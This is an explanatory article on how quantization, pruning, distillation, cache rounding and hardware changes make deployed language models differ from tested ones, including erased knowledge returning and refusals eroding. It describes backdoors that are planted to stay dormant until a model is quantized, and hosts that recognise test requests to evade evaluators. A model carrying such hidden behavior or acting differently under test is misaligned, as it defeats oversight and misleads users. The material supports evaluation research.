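# AI model behaviors that appear only after quantization, pruning, distillation or a change of hardware

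## From the tested model to the running one

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which software multiplies and adds to turn a prompt into a reply. Around the time of a model's release, its developer and sometimes a government institute test it. They give it exam questions, ask it for help with crimes, and record what it answers and what it refuses. Other people then run the model, often in a slightly different form. They round the weights so that the model fits on cheaper chips, remove parts of it, use it to train a smaller model, or run it with different software on different hardware. Any change between the tested model and the running one, whether to the weights or to the software and hardware that execute them, is called a transformation.

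A transformation that works as intended saves money and leaves the model's behavior nearly unchanged. Sometimes, though, a behavior appears that no test of the original model had shown. It may be an unwanted side effect, or somebody may have planted it. How far the transformed model's behavior can differ from the original's depends on technical choices that most users never see, so it helps to look at how those choices are made for one real model.

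### The path of GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026 as an open-weight model, so anyone may download, alter and run the weights. It was probably the most capable open-weight model at that point, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models.

Z.ai made the first change itself by publishing the weights in FP8, a format with 8 bits per weight, as well as at 16 bits each. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2-FP8 Overview* dates the FP8 release to the same day as the 16-bit one. The FP8 version is meant to save memory. GLM-5.2 has about 743 billion weights, which fill almost 1.5 terabytes at two bytes each. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips holds about 1.1 terabytes, so the 16-bit version needs more than one such server, while the 8-bit version fits on one. vLLM is a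 popular program for serving models, and its project's setup guide, *GLM-5.2*, calls the FP8 file "the practical default". Both files are released checkpoints, meaning files of weights that a developer publishes or gives to an evaluator.

CAISI downloaded the FP8 version, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to users, and ran it on its own cloud servers with three types of Nvidia chip. The model refused most of a set of openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused when CAISI used it as an agent to build software exploits. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own service or any other host, and it warns that results there may differ, especially for security and safeguards. To check that rounding to 8 bits had not damaged the model, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks, one of graduate-level science questions and one of competition mathematics. This is a sensible check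 on capability, but neither benchmark contains anything the model should refuse, so the scores give little indication of whether the 16-bit version would have refused the same requests as the FP8 version.

Most AI laboratories leave rounding and format conversion to the community and to outside hosts, as the programmer Simon Willison has noted on his blog. A prominent uploader for GLM-5.2 is Unsloth, whose page on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository, offers files from 16 bits per weight down to about one. Unsloth's *GLM-5.2-GGUF* recorded 480,497 downloads in a single month, and its suggested commands fetch a 4-bit file. The page reprints Z.ai's benchmark table, including the 91.2% on the science questions, but Z.ai measured those scores on its own model, not on Unsloth's files. Unsloth describes its larger 4-bit and 5-bit files as "generally lossless" based on its own measurements.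 It reports that the 2-bit file, which is 84% smaller than the original, has the same most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) as the original about 82% of the time. For the 1-bit file, which is 86% smaller, the figure is about 76%. These averages are useful for choosing a file, but they do not show whether the differences are harmless synonyms or affect the first word of a refusal.

Hugging Face lists 141 quantized versions of GLM-5.2 (versions with rounded weights), and not all of them were made from the file that CAISI tested. *GLM-5.2 NVFP4*, from the hosting company Modal, starts from the 16-bit weights and rounds only one type of layer to 4 bits. Its documentation gives the exact revision of its source. *GLM 5.2 W4AFP8* starts from the FP8 file, so it rounds numbers that Z.ai had already rounded, and its uploader tested it with only one serving program. These two are well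 documented, but *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that fewer than 30% of the more than 1.5 million models it counted on Hugging Face name the model they came from.

A hosting company then runs the model and sells access to it. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to such companies, offers GLM-5.2 from 18 of them under one name, and OpenRouter's *Z.ai: GLM 5.2* explains that the marketplace chooses a host for each request according to price and speed. Each host chooses its own configuration, meaning the full set of options for running the model. The vLLM guide alone covers four checkpoint formats, chips from Nvidia and AMD, an option to round the model's working memory of the conversation to 8 bits, alternative low-level routines, and limits on how many requests are handled at once. Two requests sent a minute apart may therefore run on different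 configurations, and the customer may have no way to know. The operators of the French government's public arena for comparing models, described in *compar:IA* (2026), aim to use full-precision or high-quality rounded versions, but they concede that some hosts may serve models at 8 bits or fewer without saying so.

Like GLM-5.2, some other models have many hosts. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied 29 hosting companies in late 2025 and found that 24 offered at least one DeepSeek model. They conclude that a model's name does not identify what a customer gets, and they define the service by eight variables, including the host, the limit on text length and the time of measurement.

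The chain ends with the user who runs the model at home or at work. One such user posted a log on Unsloth's page of the 4-bit file running at about three tokens per second on a workstation with two graphics cards. The user had capped the text length at a quarter of what the model allows. The program, llama.cpp, also skipped an entire block of weights used to save time by drafting several tokens ahead. None of this is misuse, but the deployed artifact, meaning the exact weights, software and settings in use, now differs in half a dozen respects from what CAISI had on its servers.

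### What each transformation does

Quantization stores weights or other values with fewer bits by rounding them to a small set of levels. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes a common method. The software splits the weights into blocks, finds the largest absolute value in each block, divides every weight in the block by it so that they all lie between −1 and 1, and replaces each result with the nearest entry in a short fixed list. Multiplying that entry by the block's largest absolute value gives an approximation of the original weight. This takes little enough computing that users can do it at home. Other methods run a sample of text, called calibration data, through the model and choose the rounding to minimize the error on that sample. This takes more computing, so one party usually does it once and distributes the result.

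A format's name does not fully specify the quantized model. *GLM 5.2 W4AFP8* and Modal's version are both 4-bit but differ in which layers they round and how. The result also depends on the tool used. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) reports that five independent codebases, all rounding one merged Llama model to the same 4-bit format, produced six outputs, no two of which matched bit for bit. The starting point is not always 16 bits either. Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 for use with 4-bit weights, according to the model card in DD54's *Kimi K3*. "Full precision" is therefore best understood as whatever number format the developer released, usually 16 or 32 bits per weight.

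Pruning removes weights or whole layers that score low on some measure of importance. The measure may be as simple as the size of a weight, or it may use calibration data to estimate how much the output would change without that weight or layer. As with quantization, the aim is a smaller and faster model.

In distillation, a smaller student model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger teacher. The student can have a different design and need not contain any of the teacher's weights, so anything it inherits comes through the training examples. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them, with no further training. People merge models to get the skills of several in one with almost no computation, and *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* found that merged language models on Hugging Face are often more popular than their parents. *Economies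 of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it takes another model's weights and then trains, quantizes or merges them. This definition includes merged models but would exclude a student trained from scratch on a teacher's outputs, even though the student may have learned most of what it does from the teacher.

The remaining transformations do not change the stored weights. A compiler translates the model's list of mathematical operations into a program for a particular chip, and may fuse or reorder steps to save time. A kernel is a low-level routine that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on that chip. An operation often has several kernels, each fastest under different conditions. Batching means processing several users' requests together, because a chip that serves them one by one is idle much of the time. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand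 Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that the choice of kernel can alter numerical results even when the checkpoint is unchanged. They also stress that such changes are silent. Conventional software with a mismatched part tends to crash or raise an error, whereas a language model with slightly different arithmetic keeps producing plausible text.

### A rounding example

Rounding can reverse a model's decision. Suppose a toy model has two weights, 0.34 and 0.33, and refuses a certain request whenever their sum exceeds 0.62. The sum is 0.67, so it refuses. Quantizing the weights to levels 0.1 apart rounds both to 0.3, so the sum falls to 0.6 and the model complies.

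Each weight changed only slightly, but the rounding errors of 0.04 and 0.03 were in the same direction, so together they exceeded the refusal's margin of 0.05. Rounding can also make a model that complied refuse. For example, weights of 0.26 and 0.355 sum to 0.615, but they round to 0.3 and 0.4, which sum to 0.7. In a real network, many thousands of errors enter each sum and largely cancel, which is why quantization works as well as it does. The error that remains is most likely to change decisions with thin margins.

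The example also shows what information rounding destroys. Every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3, and this range is the rounding cell of the level 0.3. For the block method above, Egashira and colleagues give the general form. If *s* is the largest absolute value in the block and *a*, *b* and *c* are neighboring entries in the list of levels, the cell of *b* runs from

*s*(*a* + *b*)/2 to *s*(*b* + *c*)/2.

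With *s* = 1 and levels of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, that gives 0.25 and 0.35 again. Because the levels scale with *s*, a single outlying weight of 3 in the block would stretch them to 0.3 apart. The cell around 0.3 would then run from 0.15 to 0.45, and every other weight in the block would be rounded more coarsely. Using fewer bits also makes rounding coarser, since it leaves fewer levels to cover the same range.

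Quantization maps many different full-precision models to the same quantized model. If two weights both round to 0.3, their original sum can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, while their rounded sum is always 0.6. Because the refusal threshold is 0.62, some of the original models refuse and others comply, but they all comply after rounding.

### When the order of additions matters

A change of hardware or software can shift results with every weight intact, because computers round during the calculation as well. They hold most non-integer values as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, illustrate the effect with a sum in double precision, a 64-bit format. Above 2^53 this format has room only for even integers, so 2^53 + 1 has no exact representation and the computer rounds it down to 2^53.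 Working from left to right:

2^53 + 1 − 2^53 = 0

2^53 − 2^53 + 1 = 1

The two lines are mathematically equal, but in the first the computer adds the 1 to the large number too early and loses it to rounding. Precision can also change the result. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit.

A matrix multiplication consists of long sums, which a chip computes quickly by splitting each into parts and adding them in parallel. The split determines the order of the additions, and it can depend on the chip, the compiler, the kernel and the batch size. Because each addition is rounded, a different order can give a slightly different result. The difference is normally tiny, but when two candidate tokens are almost tied, it can decide which one the model outputs, and every later token builds on that choice.

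### The problem in symbols

Szász and colleagues keep two objects apart: the network as a mathematical function, and the deployed network, which also depends on an environment covering number format, hardware, software and the order of operations. A simplified version of their notation is enough to state the general problem. Let *w* be the weights that an evaluator tests, *e* the environment in which the evaluator runs them, and *f*(*w*, *e*) the resulting behavior across all prompts. Let *T* be whatever others do to the weights afterwards, and *e*′ the environment in which they run the result. Then

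the evaluator observes *f*(*w*, *e*), on a sample of prompts;

users meet *f*(*T*(*w*), *e*′).

When a host serves the released file unchanged on other chips, *T* does nothing and only *e*′ differs. For *GLM 5.2 W4AFP8*, with CAISI's FP8 file as *w*, *T* is a further rounding to 4 bits. Modal's version fits less neatly because it and the FP8 file are separate roundings of the same 16-bit weights, *T*₂(*w*₀) and *T*₁(*w*₀), so a test of one is not a test of the weights the other was made from. In distillation, *T* also includes the text on which the student trained. The environment can also vary between runs. When the order of additions changes from run to run, Szász and colleagues model the deployed network as returning a set of possible outputs rather than one, and this can apply continuously to a host whose batches change.

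### Accidents and attacks

A running model can behave differently from the tested one by accident or because of a deliberate attack. Moonshot AI found accidental differences when it investigated odd benchmark scores for its Kimi models. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that differences between the company's own service and outside hosts were widespread, and that many could be traced to wrong settings. Egashira and colleagues demonstrated an attack by building a model whose code was free of the tested security flaws 82.6% of the time at full precision, but less than 3% of the time after a common 8-bit quantization.

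Whether a host is honest is a separate question from whether it intends to change a model's behavior. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) ranks the conduct of hosting companies from honest variation in software, through undisclosed quantization, to serving a different model. A host that secretly quantizes a model to save money may be deceiving its customers, but if refusals weaken as a result, that change in behavior is an accident. At the far end of the ranking is a host that tries to recognize test requests and sends only those to the faithful model. This host intends the difference in behavior, and it can produce one without changing the weights that the evaluator sees.

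An accidental fault has no connection with the evaluator's choice of configuration, so trying a few more configurations gives a fair chance of finding it. An attacker, however, can choose the weights with the test in mind. In the toy model, an attacker who wants the rounded pair 0.3 and 0.3, which complies, can publish any original pair that rounds to it, and will choose one that refuses. The unwanted behavior is then dormant, meaning that it is present in the weights but does not appear in the tested configuration. This is a form of backdoor, a hidden behavior that a chosen condition switches on. The condition is usually a phrase in the prompt, which a tester can at least search for. Here it is the transformation itself, so a tester who keeps *w* and *e* unchanged never triggers the behavior, whatever the prompt.

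Evaluators publish findings about *f*(*w*, *e*), but the people who rely on those findings encounter *f*(*T*(*w*), *e*′), often with a *T* that did not exist when the test was run. How much can they infer about the second from findings about the first?

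## Erased knowledge that returns after quantization

Machine unlearning is one of the clearest cases, because the test before release checks that the model lacks certain knowledge. In unlearning, a developer trains a finished model to forget chosen text while keeping its other knowledge. A developer might do this because a publisher objects that the model recites its novels, or because a person invokes the "right to be forgotten" in the EU's data protection law. Retraining from scratch without the text would solve the problem, but it costs too much for a large model. The developer instead continues training the existing model so that it becomes less likely to produce the text in a "forget set" but behaves as before on a "retain set". If the model then fails to recite the forget set or answer questions about it, the unlearning appears to have worked.

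Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that when a model has been trained to forget certain text, rounding its weights to 4 bits brings much of that text back.

### The first finding

The main experiments use MUSE, a benchmark with two parts. In BOOKS, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is material from a fan wiki about them. In NEWS, both sets are BBC articles published after August 2023. For each part, MUSE supplies an original model with 7 billion weights, trained on both sets, and a retrained model. The retrained model was trained only on the retain set, so it shows what perfect forgetting would look like.

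One of the tests gives a model the opening of a passage from the forget set and scores how closely its continuation overlaps with the real one. On BOOKS, the original model scores 99.8 out of 100, so it recites the novels almost word for word. The retrained model, which was never trained on the novels, scores 14.3. Other tests consist of questions about the forget set and the retain set.

Zhang and colleagues tested six unlearning methods, built from two basic ones. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, changing the weights to make the forget set less likely. Negative preference optimization does much the same, but its updates shrink once the text is far less likely than it was under the original model. Used alone, both methods damaged the model so badly that it scored zero on questions about the retain set. The other four methods therefore add a constraint, either continued normal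 training on the retain set or a penalty for changing the model's predictions on it.

Gradient ascent with the prediction penalty cut the recitation score on BOOKS from 99.8 to 13.0, slightly below the retrained model's. Rounding to 8 bits left the score at 12.4, but rounding to 4 bits raised it to 75.6. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a rise from 13% of the original knowledge to about 89%. The 13% is a share of the original model's 99.8, while the 89% matches a share of the 85.3 that the original scores at 4 bits. The 4-bit baseline is fairer for a quantized model because rounding also lowers the original's score. A later table in the paper lists 23.8 instead of 13.0 for this method, but the increase is large either way. Across the four constrained methods, the average share rose from 21% to 83%.

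The results above come from plain rounding to the nearest level, but the choice of 4-bit method made little difference. On NEWS, AWQ and GPTQ, two popular methods that use calibration data, gave recitation scores of 33.7 and 33.2, against 33.8 for plain rounding. The effect also appeared on a second benchmark, RWKU, which tests whether models can be made to forget famous people. After gradient ascent, the score on questions about these people was 27.6, and 4-bit rounding raised it to 49.3.

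### Recovery or damage

Quantization normally makes a model a little worse at everything, so a lower score on the forget set after rounding is not evidence of better forgetting. On RWKU, for example, one method trains the model to say that it does not know the answer, and its score on fill-in-the-blank questions about the forgotten people fell from 76.6 to 66.6 at 4 bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop to general degradation, because the method had barely reduced that score before quantization. On direct questions, where the same method had worked, the model recovered erased knowledge and its score rose from 25.7 to 47.3.

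The main results also look like recovery, and the best evidence is the scores on the retain set. In the BOOKS example, unlearning had damaged the model's knowledge of the fan wiki, cutting its score from 66.9 to 33.7. Rounding to 4 bits raised it to 51.3, about the same as the quantized original's 50.5. On NEWS, negative preference optimization without a constraint had left a model that could answer nothing. Rounding raised its retain score from 0 to 27.9 and its recitation score from 0 to 16.2. Further damage alone would be unlikely to raise these scores. Rounding seems to have removed both the intended and unintended effects of unlearning, returning the models to something close to the quantized original.

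### Why rounding undoes the change

Unlearning changes each weight only slightly. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is 0.00001 in MUSE, compared with a peak of 0.0003 in the training of Llama 3 8B. The constraint on the retain set limits the changes further. Together, these many small changes still alter the model's behavior, but quantization rounds each weight without regard to their combined effect.

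Suppose a weight is 0.33 before unlearning and 0.29 afterwards, and the 4-bit levels are 0.1 apart. Both values round to 0.3, so quantization erases the change. If the same happens to nearly every weight, the quantized unlearned model is almost identical to the quantized original, which retains knowledge of the novels because quantization is meant to preserve a model's knowledge.

Rounding to 8 bits undoes less because the levels are closer together. Zhang and colleagues write the distance between neighboring levels as

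Δ = max|*w*| / 2^(*N* − 1),

where max|*w*| is the largest absolute weight in the block and *N* is the number of bits. Going from 4 bits to 8 divides Δ by 16, so levels that were 0.1 apart are now 0.00625 apart. The weight of 0.33 becomes 0.33125 and the weight of 0.29 becomes 0.2875, and the change survives almost exactly. A change smaller than Δ can also survive if the weight happens to lie near the edge of its cell. If weights are spread evenly within their cells, a small change of size *d* crosses an edge with probability *d*/Δ, which makes survival 16 times likelier at 8 bits than at 4.

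*QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) measured these changes in a Llama 2 model that had unlearned the NEWS articles. About 83% of the weights had not changed. The average change was 0.00003 and the largest was 0.0165, while the 4-bit levels were 0.268 apart with one spacing for the whole model. With a separate spacing for each weight matrix, 99.0% of weights rounded to the same level as before unlearning at 8 bits, and 99.94% did at 4 bits.

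These figures support the mechanism, but they probably overstate the overlap in practice, since common quantizers set the spacing separately for much smaller blocks of weights. Overlap alone is also a poor predictor of recovery. At 8 bits, 99% of the weights returned to their old cells, yet the knowledge stayed erased in Zhang and colleagues' tests of 8-bit models. The other 1% of a 7-billion-weight model is 70 million weights, which may be enough to keep the knowledge erased.

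Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) offer a second explanation in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*. They moved an unlearned model's weights in random directions and plotted how the training objectives changed. The forgetting objective worsened steeply within a short distance, while the retaining objective changed much less. By this explanation, the forgetting holds only while the weights stay very close to their exact values, and rounding moves them too far.

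Both explanations may be partly right. If a narrow region were the only cause, any disturbance of similar size should break the forgetting, and there would be no particular reason for knowledge of the retain set to improve or for different methods to end up with similar scores. On NEWS, three of the four constrained methods had recitation scores between 33.2 and 34.1 after 4-bit rounding, close to the quantized original's 34.2. These results favor small updates as the main cause.

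### Attempts at a repair

If small changes to the network are the problem, the obvious remedy is to make larger ones, which Zhang and colleagues tried first. Their method, SURE, raises the learning rate tenfold but updates only the parts of the network that most influence the forget set. In the BOOKS example, it lowered the 4-bit recitation score from 75.6 to 16.4, but the 4-bit retain score also fell, to 35.5, compared with 50.5 for the quantized original. Combined with a different unlearning method, SURE reduced the score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2 even before quantization.

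Wang and colleagues train the model to forget with some of its weights already rounded. They find the roughly 0.1% of weights to which forgetting is most sensitive relative to retaining, and use rounded values for the rows containing them when computing the forgetting objective. They also update only the layers that matter much for the forget set and little for the retain set. On NEWS, the method brought the 4-bit scores on the forget set close to those of the retrained model and preserved more knowledge than SURE in the same setting. It helped less with AWQ and GPTQ, where recitation scores were 26.0 and 23.5.

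Mishra and Mehreen's method, QUAIL, adds a penalty unless the unlearned model's raw scores for possible next tokens differ from the original's by at least 0.5. They argue that this forces weights across the edges of their cells, and they report that it preserves forgetting at 4 bits. Their results on NEWS do not support this. Without the penalty, the 4-bit recitation score was 24.4. With it, the score ranged from 24.2 to 37.0 depending on the settings, and the setting they recommend gave 35.0, almost as high as the 36.2 of a quantized model that had unlearned nothing. The penalty also need not force any weight across an edge, because a token's score is a sum over many weights and can change by 0.5 without any single weight changing by much, as happens in ordinary unlearning.

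*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits unlearning to a few layers that seem to store facts. It updates one matrix in each, training the model so that its internal representation of the forget set moves away from the original. A projection step removes the parts of each update that would most disturb the retain set. On BOOKS, the recitation score was 0.05 at 16 bits and 1.56 at 4 bits. Concentrating the update in so few matrices may move each weight further, which would explain why the unlearning survives quantization, but confirming this would require measuring the weights.

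KUDA's scores at 4 bits mostly show general degradation. On BOOKS, the score on questions about the novels fell from 26.7 to 16.7, while the retain score fell from 62.0 to 48.0. The original model loses about as much on the retain set from rounding alone. But some trace of the novels may have returned, because a measure of how easily an outsider can tell that they were in the training data rose from 16.6 to 28.7. Zero is ideal on this measure, and the original model scores 56.7.

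Fang and colleagues also tested the removal of hazardous knowledge about biology and hacking, using multiple-choice questions on which guessing gives 25%. Llama 3.1 8B answered 59.6% of the biology questions correctly before unlearning, 29.2% after it, and 25.5% once the unlearned model was rounded to 4 bits. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell from 63.3% to 60.6% and then to 52.9%. The last drop is substantial, but without a 4-bit score for the original Llama it is hard to know whether KUDA made the model more fragile or rounding alone would have lowered the score as much.

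In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) present MASC, a method designed mainly for speed. It compares each token of the forget set with the model's most likely alternatives and lowers the token's score only while it is clearly ahead of them. Training stops once few such tokens remain, which took about a minute on BOOKS. Rounding to 4 bits left recitation on BOOKS unchanged at 0.9, whereas with a rival method, SimNPO, it rose from 0 to 71.3. On NEWS, rounding raised MASC's recitation score from 1.1 to 5.8 and its question score from 19.4 to 28.8, though both stayed below the retrained model's scores. At full precision, MASC lowered the retain score only from 69.1 to 65.3 on BOOKS, but from 54.9 to 23.1 on NEWS. The paper gives no retain scores at 4 bits.

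The table gives the NEWS results at 4 bits. Each group ran its own experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Model at 4 bits | Recitation of forget set | Questions on forget set | Questions on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.2 | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |
| Gradient ascent with prediction penalty | 33.8 | 50.9 | 45.8 |
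| The same with SURE | 19.3 | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| The same with the method of Wang and colleagues | 22.2 | 33.0 | 38.9 |
| QUAIL, recommended setting | 35.0 | 49.7 | 50.2 |
| KUDA | 7.9 | 0.4 | 49.1 |
| MASC | 5.8 | 28.8 | not given |

KUDA has the best combination of scores here, but its 0.4 is suspiciously low. A model that never saw the articles scores 36.0 on the same questions, so KUDA has suppressed more than what the model learned from the articles.

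### What a full-precision result could support

Plain rounding to the nearest level uses no text, so it can discard information from a model's weights but cannot add the text of a novel. Whatever the 4-bit models recited must therefore have been recoverable from the weights left after unlearning. The test at full precision could not distinguish this dormant knowledge from erased knowledge.

A good result at 4 bits would not prove erasure either. In Di Gennaro and colleagues' tests, models treated with RMU, an older method that scrambles a model's internal activations on the forget set, showed no recovery after 4-bit rounding. But an RMU-treated model answered questions about the forget set better than the retrained model did when Fang and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt to focus on certain keywords.

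The recitation score of 13.0 on BOOKS therefore supported only the claim that, at full precision and given the openings of these passages, the model reproduced the novels no more closely than a model that had not been trained on them. It was not enough evidence for a developer to tell a publisher that the novels were gone from the weights, or that a 4-bit copy would not recite them.

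## Safety behavior lost in ordinary compression

Developers train a chat model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned to predict text. Like unlearning, this training changes the weights relatively little. If rounding the weights can bring back a novel that unlearning had removed, it might also weaken refusals in a model that nobody has tampered with. In 2026, studies of ordinary compressed models found that some lost most of their refusals and others lost almost none, and that the usual quality checks often failed to show the difference.

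### Fewer refusals at the same quality

People who quantize a model usually check that it still writes well, and may take a good score as a sign that it still refuses harmful requests. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this assumption on 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. Forty were GGUF files, the format that llama.cpp reads, at up to seven levels of precision from 16 bits to 2. The other eleven were 4-bit versions made with AWQ and GPTQ. Kadadekar scored the text quality of each version, partly by similarity to reference answers, and counted how often it refused harmful requests.

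Kadadekar calls a compressed version a "hidden danger" if its quality stayed within 2 percentage points of the original's, or improved, while its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. Nine versions met this definition, including seven of the eleven made with AWQ or GPTQ. In the worst case, Llama 3.2 1B quantized with GPTQ, the refusal rate fell by 68 points while the text score rose by 8. With the 4-bit methods, the refusal rate fell by 21 to 23 points for Llama 3.2 3B and by 12 to 16 points for Mistral 7B.

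The 4-bit GGUF format Q4_K_M changed the refusal rate by less than 3 percentage points in all six models. The number of bits is therefore a poor predictor of how quantization affects refusals. One possible reason for the difference is that AWQ and GPTQ fit the rounding to calibration data, which normally contains few harmful requests, but the study did not test this.

The exact size of the drops is uncertain. Rounding should not improve a model's text by 8 points, so something else may have changed between those runs. The count also depends on how refusals are detected. When a language model judged the responses, the largest change was 57 points. No 3-bit version changed by more than 8 points, although one of the nine hidden dangers is a 3-bit file. A second judge agreed with the first on 90% of 11,470 responses, so the biggest losses are unlikely to depend on the choice of judge.

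Kadadekar also reports that all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. This is less striking than it sounds, because with six models and no relationship between the measures, chance would produce mixed signs about 97% of the time. Still, a quality score cannot replace a refusal test if it has no stable relationship to refusals.

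In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) compared several abilities within one model, Qwen3-4B. They tested it at 16 bits, at 8 bits, with AWQ and with a plainer 4-bit method called INT4, using 300 prompts per benchmark and a language model as judge.

| Share of prompts, in % | 16 bits | 8 bits | AWQ | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows explicit instructions | 83.3 | 80.3 | 77.7 | 82.3 |
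| Satisfies everyday requests | 66.0 | 62.7 | 62.3 | 57.7 |
| Complies with deceptive requests | 42.7 | 47.0 | 45.3 | 53.7 |
| Complies with unsafe requests | 14.7 | 13.3 | 11.0 | 19.0 |

INT4 barely changed how well the model followed explicit instructions but made it more likely to deceive. AWQ weakened instruction-following but slightly reduced unsafe compliance. Most of these differences are too small to trust, because gaps of six to eight points can easily arise by chance with 300 prompts, and the group did not repeat its runs. The rise in deception under INT4 is large enough to be convincing. INT4's rise in unsafe compliance is too small to be convincing by itself, but a further comparison on 426 prompts with a different judge also found a rise, from 35.9% to 44.1%.

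In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, unsafe compliance under INT4 rose from 56.7% to 77.6%, but much of this increase may not be real help with harmful tasks. Agnihotri and colleagues marked 42% of responses as incoherent because of repetition, up from 3%. When asked for an insult, the model kept repeating the word "insinuating". A judge that looks for refusals can easily misclassify such text as compliance.

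### New biased answers

Rounding can also change how a model treats groups of people. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) tested three models on 12,148 questions that mention people of different ages, genders, races, religions or incomes. None of the questions contains enough information to answer it, so the right choice is always "unknown". The other two choices each name a person, and one of them fits a stereotype. Each model answered every question five times at each of five precision levels, for a total of 911,100 responses.

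Rath and Maliakkal classified a question as unbiased if the 16-bit model never chose the stereotyped answer in five attempts. They then counted how many of these questions received at least one stereotyped answer after quantization.

| Model | Newly biased, 8 bits | Newly biased, 4 bits | Newly biased, 3 bits | Perplexity rise, 4 bits | Perplexity rise, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |
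| Mistral 7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The paper concludes that standard quality measures miss the new biases. That conclusion is too strong at 3 bits, where an 83% rise in perplexity would be hard to miss. But perplexity is a poor guide to which models gained the most bias. It rose least for Mistral, whose share of newly biased questions at 3 bits was almost three times Qwen's.

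Few of the new biases were marginal, although the criterion of one stereotyped answer in five seems loose. At 3 bits, Phi-3.5-mini chose the stereotype in 19.5% of all its answers to the formerly unbiased questions. Only 21.1% of those questions had changed at all, so it must have chosen the stereotype in about nine out of ten answers to the changed questions.

Rath and Maliakkal interpret this as a return to stereotypes that the models had absorbed in their original training. Their averages fit at least as well with a simpler account, in which the models became less willing to say that they did not know, and the additional guesses went about equally in both directions. From 16 bits to 3, the average share of "unknown" answers fell 13.3 points, from 76.4% to 63.1%, while stereotyped answers rose 6.7 points, from 17.5% to 24.2%. The remaining 6.6 points must have gone to the person who does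 not fit the stereotype.

### How an average hides changed answers

Suppose that a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests before quantization and 79 afterwards. The following results would produce those totals:

| | Refused after | Answered after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused before | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Answered before | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Total | 79 | 21 | 100 |

The refusal rate falls by only one point because the model loses eight refusals and gains seven. Yet 15 responses have changed, and a tenth of the original refusals are gone. The new refusals do not make up for the lost ones if the lost ones were for more dangerous requests. Someone who wants a harmful answer can also keep trying until they find one of the eight.

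Rath and Maliakkal cite a finding by Dutta and colleagues that quantization lowered accuracy by less than 2% but changed 5 to 16% of answers. In Rath and Maliakkal's own data, quantization to 3 bits reduced the share of stereotyped answers from 96% to 71% on questions that had usually drawn them.

Perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can hide changes in the same way when some tokens become more likely and others less. For Phi-3.5-mini at 8 bits, perplexity improved by 0.2% while 0.5% of the unbiased questions became biased. Perplexity is also usually measured on text with few harmful requests, so changes in refusals hardly affect it. This second problem explains how Kadadekar's largest losses could go unnoticed. They did not cancel out, and a simple count of refusals would have exposed them, but checks of text quality don't count refusals.

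### Rounding the cache

Hosts can round a model's key-value cache as well as its weights. The cache stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every earlier token so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. In long conversations the cache takes up much of the memory, so hosts often round it to save space. This doesn't change the released checkpoint, so comparing files won't reveal the rounding.

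In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) rounded the caches of eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, without changing the weights. They used 1,894 prompts from five benchmarks. Their main measure is the share of a model's original refusals that turn into compliance, which would be 8 out of 80, or 10%, in the table above. This measure avoids the cancellation problem but does not count new refusals, so it cannot show whether a model became less cautious overall.

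The number of bits at which refusals collapsed varied widely between models. Qwen 2.5 7B failed at 6 bits, and at 4 bits it had lost 90.3% of its refusals. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% at 4 bits. Gemma 2 9B lost only 0.8% at 3 bits but 91.8% at 2. Larger models did somewhat better. Mistral Small, with 24 billion weights, was still safe at 4 bits, but a 72-billion-weight Qwen lost 98.4% at 2.

Any quality test would have caught Qwen 2.5 7B's collapse at 6 bits, because its perplexity rose 1,803-fold and its instruction-following score fell from 69.5% to 16.8%. Mistral 7B is the more worrying case because its perplexity rose by only 3%, which a quality test could have missed. By contrast, Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity climbed to 31 at 3 bits, but it lost only 1.7% of its refusals.

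At very low precision, models can lose the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. With a 2-bit cache, Yi 1.5 9B complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had refused before. It also refused 85.2% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 2.0%.

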